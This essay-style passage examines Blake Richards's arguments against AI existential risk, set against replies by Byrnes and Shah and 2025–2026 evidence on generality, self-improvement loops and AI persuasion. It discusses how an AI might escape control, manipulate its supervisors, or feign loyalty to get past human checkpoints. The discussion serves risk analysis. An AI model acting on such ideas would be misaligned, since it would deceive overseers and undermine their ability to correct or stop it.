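Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues make the fullest recent case for specialisation in their 2026 paper on "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They argue that a system with limited resources will do better on a task if it uses none of them on unrelated tasks. Training on several tasks can help when they share structure, but it can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks need more capacity than the network has or push its settings in opposite directions. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. They think it highly unlikely that an AI built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either.

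They may well be right about that, but the comparison is with the best possible specialist. A system could be usefully general even if it always came second to a specialist. Language models are also a counterexample to any general rule that specialists win, because they overtook the specialised programs that had dominated many language tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also concede much of the case against a single system. They allow that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry might match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different queries to different parts of the network. Some large models already do this. The paper recommends combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, and Byrnes would call a sufficiently resourceful combination an AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues do reject the idea that one uniform network should do all the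 work, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on that idea.

Robotics is a harder test, and Richards kept it separate in both 2022 and 2023. A robot has to act in real time, and developers can't download physical experience as they do text. DeepMind made some progress with its successor to Gato. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a single agent that performed 141 variations of its training tasks with several kinds of robot arm, both simulated and real. With further training, it also learned to lift a gear with a type of robot it had never controlled before. The network had to be large enough to do well at the harder simulated tasks, which fits the view that specialists do better partly because capacity is limited. But every task involved handling objects, so the agent's range was limited to one kind of physical work.

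In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which it made by training its general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 to produce robot movements as well as text. Controlling a robot still took extra training, as Richards would have expected. But Google DeepMind started from a model built for conversation and code, which he had expected to be handled by a separate system from the one controlling robots.

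## Whether the doubt about generality lowers the risk

In the 2022 interview, Richards concluded from his forecast of separate systems that an AI that writes AI code won't set off a runaway, because its successors will be better only at code. He also concluded that such an AI won't be much good at manipulating the people in charge of it.

Neither conclusion depends on whether anyone calls such an AI "AGI". One reader of the interview objected that people fear machines that can do the sort of things humans do, and that defining "general" so strictly that nothing qualifies doesn't address that fear. In the discussion under *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes made the same point about a loose definition. He imagined someone reasoning that GPT-3 is fairly general and so counts as AGI, that GPT-3 is harmless, and that AGI must therefore be harmless. He called this silly, because what people call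 GPT-3 doesn't affect what a more capable system might do.

### A coding AI and its successors

Rohin Shah works at DeepMind on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In 2022 he replied to a set of quotations from the interview. He agreed with nearly all of them but didn't see why any should make people sceptical of existential risk.

In one quotation, Richards said that AI systems could not yet connect an action with an outcome a month later, though he was describing his lab's research, not arguing that powerful AI is far off. Shah agreed that systems learning from scratch by trial and error mostly couldn't do this, but he doubted that powerful AI needs it. People or other AIs could tell a system which of its steps were useful, or could check its reasoning instead of waiting for the result. A system might also learn long-term planning from ordinary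 training on a hard enough task.

Another reader then asked Shah about Richards's remarks on self-improvement. Shah mostly agreed again that making an AI better at coding makes it better at coding and not necessarily at anything else. But he denied that this rules out a runaway process. In the feedback loop he described, more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more "people" (who may be AIs), and they have more ideas, with no step requiring all-round skill.

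Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coding AI takes 12 months to build a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs six months to build the next one, which needs three, and so on. The total never reaches 24 months, however many generations there are, and none of them has to know anything about proteins or traffic. But if each successor also faces a problem twice as hard, every generation takes 12 months and there is no acceleration. So whether the acceleration continues depends on how quickly research gets harder, and Richards's doubts about generality don't bear on that.

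Specialisation could still slow the loop, because building AI also involves choosing what to try and judging the results. If coding is half the work and an AI makes it instantaneous, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Richards's conclusion therefore has some force for an AI that can only code. How much specialisation slows the loop depends on how much of the remaining work AI can do.

By late 2026, AI could do some AI research. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Pachocki was describing his own company's product, and an intern normally works on other people's ideas.

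Epoch AI gave models a tougher test, made up of 11 tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for these benchmarks. Epoch's tasks include planning research projects and designing graphics, and it judges the results by the standards it expects of human work. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

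The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

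Shah's loop needs new ideas most, so these results suggest that people were still supplying an important part of it. They fit Richards's expectation that people would keep getting better at making AI with AI's help. But the models fell short because they lacked research judgement, not because they could only code. The gap was also narrowing, since Fable's average had risen by 17 points between the two rounds.

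Each generation of models also improves on the last in areas well beyond code. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, do research on the web, analyse scientific data and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

These gains are uneven, as Richards would have expected. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and recursive self-improvement, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly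 at software engineering. A system can evidently lead across many fields without being the best programmer. Still, these are differences between broad models, none of which is a coding specialist of the kind Richards imagined.

AI models may be good at many kinds of work only because companies train them for it, not because skill at coding spreads by itself to everything else. If so, a successor's abilities depend on what its makers train it to do, not on what the makers can do themselves. The engineers who built AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could not have beaten the champions it beat. Richards partly accepts this, because he says a coding AI might generate other AIs that are good at other things.

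In his last reply, Shah says he thinks the case for existential risk holds without recursive self-improvement, as long as AI systems become significantly more capable than humanity. Ordinary research by people could also produce such systems. If Richards is right that there will be no runaway self-improvement, people may have more time to prepare, but they could still end up with machines they can't control.

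### Programming and persuasion

Shah found it very plausible that the first coding AIs would not be good at manipulating people, but he thinks an AI would not need to be persuasive to escape control. The kind of AI Byrnes has in mind builds other AIs when it needs them, so it could also train one to write its advertising copy.

Those replies assume Richards is right that programming and persuasion are separate talents, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that one system can easily have both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political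 topic.

The strongest human group were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
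|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from comparing them with AI in the same round, while the other leads are based on comparisons with AI in all the policy experiments.

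In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

All the AI persuaders were general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that also write code. Opus 4.6, which was consistently the most persuasive, is a strong programmer. The researchers gave the models written instructions to argue by providing information. This is good evidence against Richards's view that an AI would have to specialise in persuasion.

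The AI seems to have won mainly by drawing on a lot of knowledge and writing fast, not through a special talent for persuasion. This also counts against Richards, because a language model has the knowledge and speed anyway. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

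Persuading a stranger about policy is still very different from manipulating the people who supervise an AI. These participants had signed up for paid surveys and had little at stake, whereas supervisors know they are dealing with an AI and may be watching for tricks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The experiments remove the reason Richards gave for thinking an AI couldn't deceive its supervisors, though they don't show how well it could.

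### What would change his mind

Richards proposed a test in 2022 that nobody has run, which was to make systems larger without changing anything else and see whether they stopped showing "weird behaviors". Companies have since changed how they train their models and also made them bigger, so we can't tell from progress since 2022 what scale alone would have done. Richards thought inventions such as the transformer had been necessary for GPT-3. Shah suspected older designs could have matched it with much more data and computing power, at a cost nobody would have paid by then.

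AI systems still behave weirdly, but in different ways than before. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. He finds that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. Hong gives an example of a subtler failing, in which the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Current systems still fail the standard Richards set, which has people try as hard as they can to find oddities.

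It isn't clear why doubt about generality should reassure anyone. One reader of the interview replied that an AI could speed up research or even take over the world while still making silly mistakes now and then. People make silly mistakes too and can still be dangerous, so such mistakes don't prove that an AI is no threat. AIs will be better than people at some things and worse at others, and human failings might look just as odd to them. Another reader suggested collecting ordinary human mistakes and asking people to guess whether a person or an AI had made them.

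### The argument from dependence

In 2023 Richards made a case against extinction fears that has little to do with generality. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues remark that there are many forms of intelligence. But they suppose for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, and argue that even this would be extremely unlikely to wipe people out.

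Richards and his co-authors first argue that more intelligent species do not naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants. One species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it or ruining its environment. Richards and his co-authors think AI can't do any of this, because people supply its electricity and chips, would have to give it weapons, and decide how many data centres to build.

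A superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needs humans, much as humans need plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve them. That might change if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making all ran without people. The essay describes each major step towards such an economy as a checkpoint where people could see the danger growing and intervene.

Richards argued on the Super Data Science Podcast that species compete for dominance only when they occupy the same niche, and that the niches of humans and AI are complementary. He concluded that an intelligent AI that wanted to survive would cooperate with humans, and the prospect of superintelligence makes him more confident of this. He fears "dumb AI systems" much more than intelligent ones.

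The argument in 2022 was that AI would be too narrow to take over, while the argument in 2023 was that a broad enough intelligence would understand how much it depends on people. These views are compatible if narrow systems couldn't take over and broad ones wouldn't try to. But they leave out a system that is capable enough to do enormous damage and lacks the wisdom or motivation to avoid it.

Byrnes had already described the niches differently in his 2022 reply. He says the human niche includes living on every continent, walking on the Moon and inventing computers and nuclear weapons, and he worries about AI that can occupy that same niche. Today's AI depends on people for its hardware, but companies want it to do more and more of the work people do, so the two niches are likely to overlap more over time.

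A critic of the Noema essay replied that AI's dependence on humans is real "for now", and that governments have military and economic reasons to hand over more and more infrastructure. The critic also cited the grizzly bears that once lived around Los Angeles. Richards answers such examples by saying that humans who destroy other species endanger themselves, which he calls stupidity, not intelligence. That is a good answer for species that people rely on, but Californians got along without their grizzlies. If an intelligent agent protects only what it needs, humans would be safe only while AI needed them.

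Dependence on people is also weaker protection against losing control than against extinction. An AI that needed people to run power plants would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but no obvious reason to let them decide anything. Richards said on the podcast that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity or enslave it, but his argument supports the first claim much better than the second.

### What an AI would want

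The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would want to survive and would act sensibly on that wish. A trained system's goals depend heavily on its loss function, the formula that scores how badly it is doing and that training is meant to reduce. *Response to Blake Richards* gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. With a different scoring rule, the same program would become superhuman at suicide chess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces.

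Byrnes says that nobody knows which loss functions would make a brain-like AI try to bring about a flourishing world, or even which would ensure that it isn't trying to exterminate humanity. He suggests working out which built-in drives produce human friendship, envy and a sense of justice, and encourages Richards, who has studied both the cortex and the brainstem, to join in. A commenter objected that architecture matters more than the loss function and that perhaps no loss function is safe. Byrnes accepted that there may be no safe one. Because of this gap in knowledge, one can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it will cooperate with people, though the gap doesn't show that it will turn against them.

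Checkpoints are a better defence, because mines and chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide. The checkpoints work only if people recognise the danger and are willing to stop. The essay's critic thought this wishful, since a superintelligence could feign loyalty like an employee who cares only about the salary. But the critic also admitted they could not describe how the superintelligence would win, so the objection gives a reason to doubt the defence without proving that it would fail.

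Richards and colleagues anticipate that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend developing software to combat manipulation and teaching people to resist it, as companies now do with phishing. The persuasion experiments suggest that the teaching will be difficult, because participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

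### Finite attention

The rest of the Noema essay is about priorities. Richards and his co-authors compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, so they think this reasoning shuts down debate. They support some research on extinction risks but don't want AI extinction to rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Laws and funding are limited, and rules written for a future superintelligence may make present problems harder to solve. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system off the internet, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

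Byrnes was answering an earlier version of this view, a tweet in which Richards found it "kinda funny" to worry about superintelligence when dumb AI already has so much power over people's lives. Byrnes replies that misuse of AI is no more a reason to ignore AI accidents than heart disease is a reason to ignore rising seas. Both problems can be real, and they share some causes, such as the difficulty of inspecting what a large model has learned.

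This doesn't fully answer the essay, which says the two compete for attention, not that only one is real. Byrnes concedes in a footnote that trade-offs exist. As an example, he then imagines a 10% chance that out-of-control AI kills 8 billion people within 20 years. The expected loss would be 800 million lives, enough to justify a high priority without assuming infinite stakes. He imagines Richards replying that the chance is one in a "gazillion", which would not justify it. Byrnes puts the chance well above 10%, and Richards gives no figure. The choice of priorities depends on this probability, not on whether other problems exist.

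Richards himself accepts that much of the danger is real. He told the podcast that it is possible, perhaps even likely, that misaligned AI systems will soon do things their makers did not anticipate, with potentially "very negative consequences". He favours outside audits of AI models and wants people to make the final decision in any military use.

Richards's example of a dumb system is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which launches Russia's nuclear weapons automatically and ends the world. An accident like that would be an existential catastrophe without any superintelligence. Richards rejects the idea of a rogue superintelligence and finds a narrow system with too much power more frightening.
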